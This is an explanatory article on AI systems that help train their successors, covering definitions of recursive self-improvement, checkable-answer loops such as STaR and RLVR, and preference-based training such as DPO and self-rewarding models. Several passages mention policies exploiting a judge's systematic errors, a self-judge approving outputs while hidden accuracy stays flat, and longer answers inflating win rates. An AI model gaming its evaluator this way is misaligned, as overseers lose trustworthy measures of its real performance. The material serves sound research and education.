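# AI models that train their successors: how the methods work and how far they have been shown to scale

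## What it means for a model to train its successor

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, increasingly use existing models to make new ones. An existing model may write the text the new one learns from, grade the new one's answers, or run the experiments a laboratory uses to choose its training methods. In each case the new model is the older one's successor, even if it is only an updated version of the same model. Much of the discussion uses the term "recursive self-improvement", which some people apply to all of these practices and others only to a far more ambitious process that no laboratory has yet shown.

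In the simplest version, a developer starts with a model and, say, ten thousand school mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a short program discards every solution whose last line doesn't match the known answer. The developer then trains the model further on the remaining solutions. If this works, the new model gets more such problems right and can write the solutions for the next round, including correct solutions to some problems on which all eight earlier attempts failed.

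In the mathematics round, the model wrote the worked solutions, but people decided to work on school mathematics, picked the problems, wrote the checking program, and chose the number of attempts (eight) and the training method. A model might therefore take over four jobs from people: writing the training data, scoring it, choosing the training method, and deciding what to research. In the mathematics round, it did only the first. A developer who wants better essays and has a model grade them also hands over the scoring. An agent, which is a model running in a loop with tools such as a code editor and a computer to run its code on, takes over at least part of the choice of method.

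Deciding what to research is the hardest of the four to hand over. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an April 2026 project in which agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and wrote the rubric, the list of criteria for scoring the results. The work was divided this way because an agent that tunes a training method has a score to aim at, whereas choosing a research problem includes deciding what is worth scoring, so there is no score yet to guide the choice.

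### How a model learns, and from what

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a stretch of text into a probability for each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) that might come next. The model writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Training means changing the weights. In pretraining, the developer runs the model through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the word that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably give helpful answers. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples for a specific purpose, such as questions paired with good answers. The mathematics round is fine-tuning in which the model wrote the examples.

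In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own answers instead of imitating examples. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. Practitioners call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing what to write next. If the policy π gives answer y to prompt x with probability π(y|x), and r(x, y) is the reward, training adjusts the weights to raise the average of r(x, y) over the answers that π itself produces. The mathematics round is similar but cruder, since right answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and the developer trains only on the right ones. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes a good answer from one that merely scores well, so the result depends heavily on where r comes from.

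*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes two kinds of evaluator. A verifier carries some guarantee of soundness, while a judge is a learned or prompted evaluator without one. A program that checks a formal proof line by line is a verifier. A suite of software tests is also one in a looser sense, though it covers only the behavior it tests. A model that reads two essays and picks the better one is a judge, and it can make systematic errors that a policy may learn to exploit. The survey defines self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where "better" means whatever the evaluator measures. If the evaluator is wrong, a system can meet this definition without getting better.

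### When the means of improving also improve

In the mathematics loop, the answers on file never change, so every round trains the model towards the same outside standard. Once the model meets that standard, the loop can't improve it further. Chen, Wang and Qu call this bounded self-refinement. They contrast it with open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement and no fixed outside standard remains.

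*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, defines recursive self-improvement slightly differently. It uses the term "improver", written φ, for everything that selects experience, constructs feedback, produces updates and accepts changes. Ordinary learning leaves φ unchanged from one round to the next (φ<sub>t+1</sub> = φ<sub>t</sub>), while recursive self-improvement also revises φ. Under this definition, a system that rewrites its own way of improving still counts as recursive if an outside test stays fixed. This definition seems more useful, because without a fixed test it would be very hard to tell whether the new way of improving was better than the old one.

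The mathematics loop falls in between. Its successor writes the next round's solutions, so the model writing the data improves even though the procedure stays the same. The robotics review classifies components by use, so the same weights belong to the learner when the model answers a question and to the improver when it produces training examples. Deciding whether the loop is recursive therefore requires measuring whether the later version is a better improver, which a diagram of the system can't show.

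Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), long before the technology existed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument does not establish how much better each machine would be or what resources it would take to build. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, with popularising the phrase. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky used it more precisely, to mean self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve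 as well as its performance on tasks.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest version, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a routine that searches for proofs and with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and the utility it is to maximise, such as expected future reward. It must prove that switching to a particular new program now brings higher utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes continuing to search for something better, so a rewrite that passes is worth more than waiting. The rewrite may also replace the proof searcher, which makes the scheme recursive. The machine has to ignore every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory. Nobody knows how to prove that a rewrite of a modern language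 model is useful in this sense, and today's systems use test scores instead of proofs.

### What people mean by the term

Leading companies do not agree on a definition, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others require AI that pursues the improvement fully autonomously. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the story that under the looser definition this is not new, because people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

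*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly as AI helping with its own research and development, which produces better systems that help more in turn. The "self" refers only to the structure of the process, which feeds back into itself, so no single program needs to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows the process to be spread across agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, but it requires improvements from one cycle to add to the capacity for further improvement, a condition that the loosest usage drops. AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that this condition is met. Wen (2026), in a survey also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, makes much the same point about repeated optimisation.

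Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Der Spiegel (2026) reports a stricter test, under which a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into tasks by itself. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that researchers who build software agents often apply the term to loops that revise an agent's prompts, tools and memory, which are parts of what engineers call the harness. These loops leave the model's weights frozen, so no model in them trains a successor.

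Some of this disagreement is about how much people still do. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, such as code that a model has proposed. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test result guides the improvement, and people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers in their survey describe a human on the loop, though they acknowledge that outsiders can see only what laboratories publish about their practice.

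OpenAI draws a similar boundary with job titles. Its "automated research intern", which the company says it now has, carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The "automated AI researcher" it wants to build would set its own research questions and work with less human input (Fortune, 2026). The main difference is who decides what to research. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scale, proposed by scientists in China, that runs from development led largely by people to systems that improve how they improve. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, reads the scale as a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans. Peter Bentley of University College London is more skeptical. He notes that computer systems that refine themselves in response to feedback have existed for decades, and argues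 that a recursively self-improving system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

Anthropic writes that full recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", and OpenAI aims to have its automated researcher by March 2028. The Los Angeles Times reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in March 2026 that fully automated model improvement might arrive by the end of that year and no later than 2027. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no disclosed system yet sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

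### Five different claims

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates five claims that people might be making when they say a self-improvement loop "works", and sets out the evidence each one needs. It also distinguishes the development signal, which is the score the loop uses to decide what to keep, from an audit. An audit tests the result on tasks that played no part in those decisions, with a grader that does not share the development judge's systematic errors. The two can give very different results. In one study the paper cites, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In another, a robot's revised skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the target task.

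The earlier mathematics loop can illustrate the five claims side by side. In this version, an agent runs the loop, choosing the problems and training settings, and can rewrite its own instructions between rounds. All the scores below are invented results from an audit of 100 fresh problems.

The most modest claim is that the final model is better than the starting model. For example, the starting model solves 40 of the problems and the model after four rounds solves 55, with the same number of attempts allowed to each. This leaves open whether the loop itself caused the improvement, since the developer might have reached 55 by using the same computing power in a simpler way, such as drawing many answers from the original model and picking the best.

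A further claim is that gains accumulate over rounds, and testing it requires an audit after every round. Scores of 40, 45, 49, 52 and 55 would support it. Scores of 40, 55, 54, 55 and 55 end at the same score, but the entire gain came from the first round.

Another claim is that the loop works when rerun. Two more complete runs from the original model might end at 54 and 56, which would support the claim, or at 41 and 38, which would mean the 55 was lucky. Retesting the finished 55-point model can't settle this, because it measures the noise in the test rather than the variation between runs of the loop.

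The mathematics scores from the original run cannot show whether the agent has become a better improver. By the fourth round it is working on a 52-point model, which may be easier or harder to raise than the one it began with. The remedy, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test, is to give the first-round and fourth-round agents the same 40-point model and the same budget, then audit the two successors. If the first-round agent raises the model to 45 and the fourth-round agent raises it to 48, the agent has become a better improver. Of the 26 studies in their sample that claim a better improver, only 4 make this comparison.

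The last claim is compounding, which means that the improver's gains themselves grow. Showing this requires a series of swap tests, counting all the resources used. For example, gains would be compounding if the second version of the agent beat the first by one point, the third beat the second by two, and the fourth beat the third by four. This is the claim closest to Good's explosion. If the margins were instead four, two and one, each version would still be better than the last at improving models, but the gains would be shrinking toward zero.

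These claims do not form a sequence in which each one requires the one before it. A loop whose improver never changes can produce a better model, accumulate gains and do so on every rerun, and many useful systems work this way. A later improver can also win a swap test even though the run that produced it had stopped making gains, perhaps because the model had learned all it could from the problem set.

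## Learning from answers that can be checked

In each round of the mathematics loop, the model writes several solutions to every problem, and the developer retrains it on the ones that pass the check. How well this works depends mostly on how often the model can already solve the problems and how often the checker makes mistakes.

If a model solves a given problem with probability p in one attempt, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. With eight attempts, a model that is right 30% of the time produces at least one correct answer with probability 0.94. At 5% the probability is 0.34, and at 0.1% it is below 0.01, so the hardest problems yield almost no correct solutions. With eight attempts per round, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time supplies an average of about seven correct solutions, while one that it solves 5% of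 the time supplies 0.4.

If the checker is exact, every solution it accepts has the right final answer, but many checkers are not exact. Suppose one accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. When the model is right 30% of the time, 27 of every 100 attempts are right and accepted, and 14 are wrong and accepted, so 66% of the training data is correct. When the model is right 5% of the time, 4.5 right answers and 19 wrong ones are accepted, so only 19% of the data is correct. The checker multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2) in both cases, but on hard problems the starting odds are so low that most of the training data is still wrong.

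More rounds may not fix this, because a checker tends to make the same mistake every time it checks the same answer. If its mistakes fell at random and each successor matched its training data exactly, accuracy would rise from 30% to 66%, then 90%, then 97%. But suppose the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70%, and the checker always accepts that wrong answer. Accuracy on that question would fall to 28% after one round of filtering and retraining, and to 26% after two.

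### From STaR to reinforcement learning

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the version that later work on reasoning builds on, in *STaR*. They wanted to train a model to reason before it answers, but their large sets of questions came with answers and no worked reasoning. They gave about ten worked examples to GPT-J, a public model with six billion weights, and had it write reasoning for thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer and trained on it. In each round, they started again from the original GPT-J and trained it on the newest data, to avoid overfitting.

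They found that this loop eventually stalls, because a problem that the model never solves gives it nothing to learn from. To fix this, they showed the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and then deleted the hint from the training example. This adds hard problems to the data, but it can also add wrong reasoning. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried the same method in preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data* and got many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning.

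On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday situations, STaR scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. Zelikman and colleagues ran the training loop on these questions until scores levelled off and reported the best result, so the 72.5% may be slightly high. A random guess passes the check one time in five, so some of the reasoning in the training data was probably bad. On addition, GPT-J began below 1% on two-digit sums and near zero on longer ones. After 16 rounds it scored 89.5% across sums of one to five digits, while a model trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning scored 76.3%.

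Singh and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, applied the method to larger models. Their version, ReST-EM, samples many solutions per problem instead of STaR's one, and uses no hints. They ran it on Google's PaLM 2 models with 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. The models improved more from their own filtered solutions than from solutions written by people, and larger models gained more. The improvement shrank after a couple of rounds, which the researchers attribute to possible overfitting on a small set of problems. Like STaR, ReST-EM retrains the original model each round. Continuing to train the latest model instead gave similar scores on the trained task but much lower scores on other tasks.

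The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure, and it makes clear what each round aims at. If π<sub>t</sub> is the current policy, r is the 1-or-0 reward and p<sub>t</sub>(x) is the policy's chance of solving problem x, the target for the next model is

π<sub>t+1</sub>(y|x) = π<sub>t</sub>(y|x) · r(x, y) / p<sub>t</sub>(x).

The target is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the probabilities of the correct ones scaled up. After one round, a model that matched this target exactly would always solve every training problem it had any chance of solving, and more rounds wouldn't help with the others. Later rounds are useful because training a neural network on the problems it solves also changes what it does on the ones it doesn't.

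The same idea is now mostly called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call it the key driver behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In RLVR, the developer updates the model continually on fresh attempts instead of once per round, and uses wrong answers as well as right ones.

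*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such algorithm, DAPO, weights a model's attempts in training. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, there is no difference to learn from and the algorithm drops the group. When the model solves a problem 5% of the time, this happens to two groups out of three, so training stalls as it does in STaR.

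Even an exact verifier doesn't guarantee stable training. Chen, Wang and Qu report training runs on programming tasks in which the share of first attempts that passed rose and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, although the reward was a pass-or-fail check. Standard penalties for drifting too far from the earlier model did not prevent the collapse.

All of these methods rely on people to supply the problems. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two systems from 2025, instead use self-play, in which a model also generates the problems. In Absolute Zero, one model proposes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the true output. The model then has to predict the output, or work out a missing input or program. It is rewarded for proposing tasks that it solves sometimes but not always, so the tasks get harder as it improves. R-Zero uses two copies of a base model,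 a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. It has no interpreter and treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct. Both teams reported higher scores on mathematics benchmarks.

Chen, Wang and Qu call this the zero-data regime. The name slightly overstates the case, because the base model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. People still choose the kind of task and, in Absolute Zero, supply the interpreter. The interpreter ensures that the answers are correct, but there is no guarantee that the tasks are worth learning.

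### Recognising a good answer and producing one

R-Zero raises the question of how a model can learn from its own opinion of its own work. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured when this is possible. They took a generator f and a checker g, which may be the same model, and compared the accuracy of f's answers before and after g filters them. Writing J for average accuracy, they define the generation-verification gap as

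gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f).

A positive gap means the answers that pass the checker are better than the model's usual ones, so training on them should help. Because a strong model has little room left to improve, the paper also defines a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the distance to a perfect score and averages the results. With the earlier checker and a model that is right 30% of the time, the gap is 36 points and the relative gap is 0.36/0.70, or about half. If the checker accepted wrong answers as readily as right ones, both gaps would be zero.

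Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from models of several families and had each model check its own answers. The table gives results for Alibaba's Qwen-2 family. Each cell shows the model's ordinary accuracy in percent, then the points gained from filtering.

| Model size (weights) | School mathematics | Trivia | 4×4 sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2 (+0.2) | 6.5 (−0.1) | 0.7 (−0.1) |
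| 1.5 billion | 48.8 (+1.3) | 13.9 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.0) |
| 7 billion | 76.4 (+2.4) | 29.1 (+0.8) | 2.1 (−0.1) |
| 72 billion | 81.7 (+2.5) | 41.5 (+0.3) | 8.8 (+17.0) |

Checking answers to trivia questions doesn't help models of any size, because a model that doesn't know who won a race can't tell whether "Smith" is the right answer either. On Sudoku, only the largest models benefited from checking, even though large grids are computationally hard to solve and finished ones are quick to check. Smaller models probably can't carry out even that simple check reliably. The gap between solving and checking therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

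With some ways of asking the model to check its answers, the relative gap rose steadily with the computing power used for pretraining, which suggests that stronger models have more to gain from their own judgment. Song and colleagues found this pattern in base models but much less consistently in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, so it may not hold for the systems people use. When they varied the generator and the checker separately, a better checker widened the gap and a better generator narrowed it, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

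When they ran the loop repeatedly with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion weights, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on school mathematics and after four on harder competition problems. Larger models did not keep improving for longer than smaller ones. Part of the first-round gain in the two smaller models came from learning to put the answer where the grading program looked for it, not from better reasoning.

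*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of how such a loop can help. A basic result of information theory implies that a model training on its own output can't create information it didn't already contain. But some of the information it contains may be hard to extract. A language model can easily compute the probability it assigns to a complete answer, but finding the most probable one is very hard in general, because there are so many candidates and the model writes them one word at a time. The model may therefore be able to recognise good answers that it rarely produces.

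They call the process that fixes this sharpening. Let r<sub>self</sub>(y|x) be any score for answer y that comes from the base model alone, such as the probability it assigns to y. A sharpened model is one that approximately gives, for each prompt x,

arg max<sub>y</sub> r<sub>self</sub>(y|x),

the answer that the base model itself scores highest. In practice one draws N answers, keeps the top-scoring one and trains on it. The successor then produces in a single attempt what the older model needed N attempts to find.

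Sharpening can fail if the score doesn't track correctness, because training then makes the model more consistent without making it more accurate. It can also fail if the best answer is so rare that sampling never finds it. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows with 1/π(y*|x), where π(y*|x) is the model's probability of giving the top-scoring answer y* to prompt x. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand therefore takes on the order of a thousand samples. They also prove that reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can escape this limit, but only under strong assumptions about the model's structure.

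In their modest experiments, they sampled 50 answers per question, kept the one with the highest probability under the model, and trained on those. Accuracy for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini rose by 19% on competition mathematics and by 2% on school mathematics, compared with the model before this training picking the most probable word at each step. Mistral-7B's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 9%, give or take 5.5. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they are somewhat optimistic.

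### When agreement or confidence replaces the check

The most popular score of this kind is a majority vote, which samples many answers from the model and treats the most common one as correct. Whether this works depends on how the model's errors are distributed. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. The right answer wins the vote, and training on it could take the model's accuracy towards 100%. If the model still gives the right answer 30% of the time but gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins and training takes accuracy towards zero.

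Huang and colleagues found that choosing among finished answers by vote, without training on the result, generally helped more than picking the answer with the highest probability. Singh and colleagues mention a 2022 project that trained on majority answers for simple mathematics, but for only one round. R-Zero trains on majority answers over repeated rounds. It rewards the challenger most for questions on which the solver's answers split about evenly. The solver can learn most from these questions if the answer key is right, but a vote is also least likely to produce the right answer to them.

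Chen, Wang and Qu's survey describes a failure in models that handle images as well as text. Rewarding self-agreement made the models' answers more consistent, but the models made too little use of the picture and relied on what the wording of the question made likely. The survey also describes a method that worked without an outside check. It starts from unlabelled questions, filters the model's solutions by asking the model to verify them, and improves results in mathematics, science and coding. The survey's general finding, though, is that self-improvement is strongest with formal verifiers and weakest when a model assesses itself unaided.

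A model's confidence appears to stop being useful for scoring its own answers sooner than reasoned checking does. Song and colleagues tested a version in which the score was the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct" after reading its own answer. The gap disappeared after one round, compared with two or three rounds when the model wrote out its reasons before judging. Training on successes may also make confidence a less reliable reward. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR-style training often greatly worsens calibration, the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right.

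Song and colleagues also tested how the checker's quality affects the loss of variety. When a 7-billion-weight model filtered its own answers, it got better at solving problems in one attempt, but when given many attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems after each round. Using a model ten times larger as the filter didn't prevent this decline, because the larger model also accepted some wrong answers and the smaller one settled on them. Filtering against the true answers stopped the decline.

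### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR, even with an exact verifier, teaches a model to solve problems that it couldn't solve before or only makes it more reliable on those it could. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of which problems the model can solve at all.

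Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might solve problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. If training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. Within 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly have solved A and very probably B, while the trained model can no longer solve B.

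Yue and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all their comparisons. They tested base models of 7 to 32 billion weights against versions that various teams had trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, in some cases by close to 30%, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. In the researchers' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

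A model given 256 attempts could reach a right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems from the base model and 23 of 25 from the trained one. Results in programming show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, as it would if it could already produce them, but this test used only two problems and is weaker evidence.

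They conclude that current RLVR is bounded by the base model, unlike distillation, which means training on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. This helps a developer with access to a stronger model, but a laboratory training the strongest model in the world has no stronger model to distill from.

Other results fit this conclusion less well. Singh and colleagues report that ReST-EM improved pass@k as well as pass@1, and Song and colleagues saw no loss over many attempts when they filtered against true answers. Wrong answers that the checker accepted can't explain the losses that Yue and colleagues measured, since their verifiers compared answers with a key or ran tests. The training procedure is a more likely cause. ReST-EM runs for a few rounds, restarts from the original model each time and ignores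 wrong answers, while RLVR keeps training the same model for hundreds of steps. None of these studies compared the two directly, so this is a guess.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side, and its full title ends "Beyond the Base Model". A curriculum is a planned sequence of training problems, typically from easier to harder, and it could help a model solve problems that the base model rarely solves. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. One attempt succeeds about 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 256 attempts succeeds about 22% of the time. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 95%, a single attempt at the long problem succeeds about 60% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now usually solve in one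 attempt a problem that it would usually have failed to solve in 256. STaR's addition results look similar, although in that case hints supplied correct answers that the model could not have found alone.

Yue and colleagues tested open models on single-turn problems with the training recipes of early 2025. Letting the model make 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 slightly improved its results over many attempts, but the base model still overtook it. They left open whether much larger training runs would surpass the base model. Their results are strong evidence that the recipes they tested mostly made existing abilities more reliable, but much weaker evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning in general.

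The loss of variety matters when a model trains its successor, whichever side is right about new abilities. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of a model's k attempts at a problem is correct, so it is also the chance of getting a correct solution to train on. A successor with higher pass@1 and lower pass@256 is better to use today, but it will find fewer solutions to hard problems for the next round to learn from.

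## Using a model's preferences as the reward

No program can check which of two essays is better, so a developer can't improve a model's essays by filtering its attempts the way the mathematics loop does. A majority vote doesn't work either, because two good essays almost never match word for word. Even translations of the same sentence vary too much for a simple vote, the problem that *Semantic Voting* tries to solve.

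Comparing two pieces of writing is often easier than producing the better one. *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* (Sui and Hooi, 2026) argues that comparing is also easier and more reliable than scoring each piece separately. If a model's comparisons are good enough, they can replace the answer key. As with checkable answers, this depends on the generation-verification gap, but here nobody has the right answers needed to measure that gap.

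### From comparisons to training

A judge's comparisons can conflict with one another, and training needs a consistent signal. The Bradley-Terry model provides one by giving each answer a hidden score V and assuming that

P(a beats b) = exp(V<sub>a</sub>) / (exp(V<sub>a</sub>) + exp(V<sub>b</sub>)).

Suppose a judge prefers essay A to essay B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 60 of 100. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so A's score is ln 3, or about 1.1, above B's, and B's is ln 1.5, or about 0.4, above C's. A's score is then about 1.5 above C's, so the judge should prefer A to C about 82% of the time, even though the two were never compared. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to all of them doesn't change the predictions. If the judge prefers C to A, no scores fit all the comparisons exactly, and the usual choice is the set of scores that makes the observed results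 most likely.

The standard way to train on such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then freeze it and train the policy to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the separate reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y<sub>w</sub> and a rejected answer y<sub>l</sub>, it adjusts the policy π to reduce

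−log σ( β [ log(π(y<sub>w</sub>|x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>w</sub>|x)) − log(π(y<sub>l</sub>|x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>l</sub>|x)) ] ).

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen reference model, usually the policy before this training, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), and β is a constant. Training makes the preferred answer more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it is under the reference model. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with an answer's score defined as β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the reference model.

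When training starts, the policy and the reference are identical, so both scores are zero and the formula gives the preferred answer a 50% chance of winning. With β at 0.1, reaching 75% requires the ratio between the two answers' probabilities to grow by a factor of 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so if both answers are 300 words long, it is enough to raise each word's probability by about 2% in the preferred answer and lower it by about 2% in the other.

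### Written principles in place of human labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large-scale use of preferences generated by a model. The team at Anthropic wanted an assistant that refuses harmful requests and explains why. An earlier assistant had learned to be evasive because crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The new method replaced human harmlessness labels with about ten written principles, which the team called a constitution.

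In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful prompt, such as a request for help hacking a neighbor's wifi. The researchers then tell it to criticise its answer using one of the principles, picked at random, and to rewrite the answer. After several revisions, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the final versions. In the second stage, this fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model answers a multiple-choice question about which better follows a principle. The researchers train a reward model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning. This stage became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

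The principles replace instructions to human annotators, so a developer can change the goal of training by editing a sentence instead of collecting new labels. The method still relies heavily on people. Bai and colleagues chose the principles in what they call "a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and crowdworkers wrote harmful prompts and supplied all the comparisons for helpfulness. The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains on it, so the method is not a repeated loop.

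Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk with pairs of models and choose the better replies. They then turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used in chess and are closely related to Bradley-Terry scores. Among models with 52 billion weights, those trained on AI feedback were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained on human labels. The comparison somewhat favors AI feedback, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, while the human-feedback models had learned from workers who rewarded evasiveness.

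Anthropic's researchers also tested how well language models judge replies, using 438 pairs that the researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models that reasoned step by step before choosing did nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and larger models did better. Because the researchers wrote and ranked the test conversations themselves, the test measures agreement with Anthropic's idea of a good reply. A 2023 comparison by another team, cited in later work on self-rewarding models, found human and AI feedback about equally effective.

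### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that a frozen reward model limits what the policy can learn, because the judge never improves. In their method, the same model writes and grades the answers, so each successor also becomes the judge for the next round.

The researchers started with Llama 2 70B, a public model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 prompts with answers written by people. They added 1,630 examples of grading, made in much the same way as STaR makes its reasoning. A model assessed several answers to each question and gave each answer a mark out of five, and the researchers kept the assessments whose marks ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had.

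In each round, the model writes four answers to each new prompt and grades each answer three times, adding points for qualities such as relevance, completeness and clarity. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a pair for DPO, unless their scores are equal. The first self-graded round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. The contrast between good and bad answers seems to matter, since fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone did not help.

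The model can also write the prompts, but in the main experiments a separate, fixed chat model wrote them. Another outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, compared versions of the model during training, and the researchers used its choices to decide when to stop.

The table shows the model after fine-tuning on the human data and after each self-graded round. The win rate is the share of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

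| | Human data only | One self-graded round | Two self-graded rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings of answers (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| School mathematics (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Harder science questions (%) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Factual questions (%) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

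The final model's win rate was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.2%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.8%). Some of the gain may come from length, since answers more than doubled in length and judges tend to favor long ones. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one. Each later model had a larger advantage over an ordinary fine-tuned model. This supports the results judged by GPT-4, but the sample is small and length could have influenced the researchers too.

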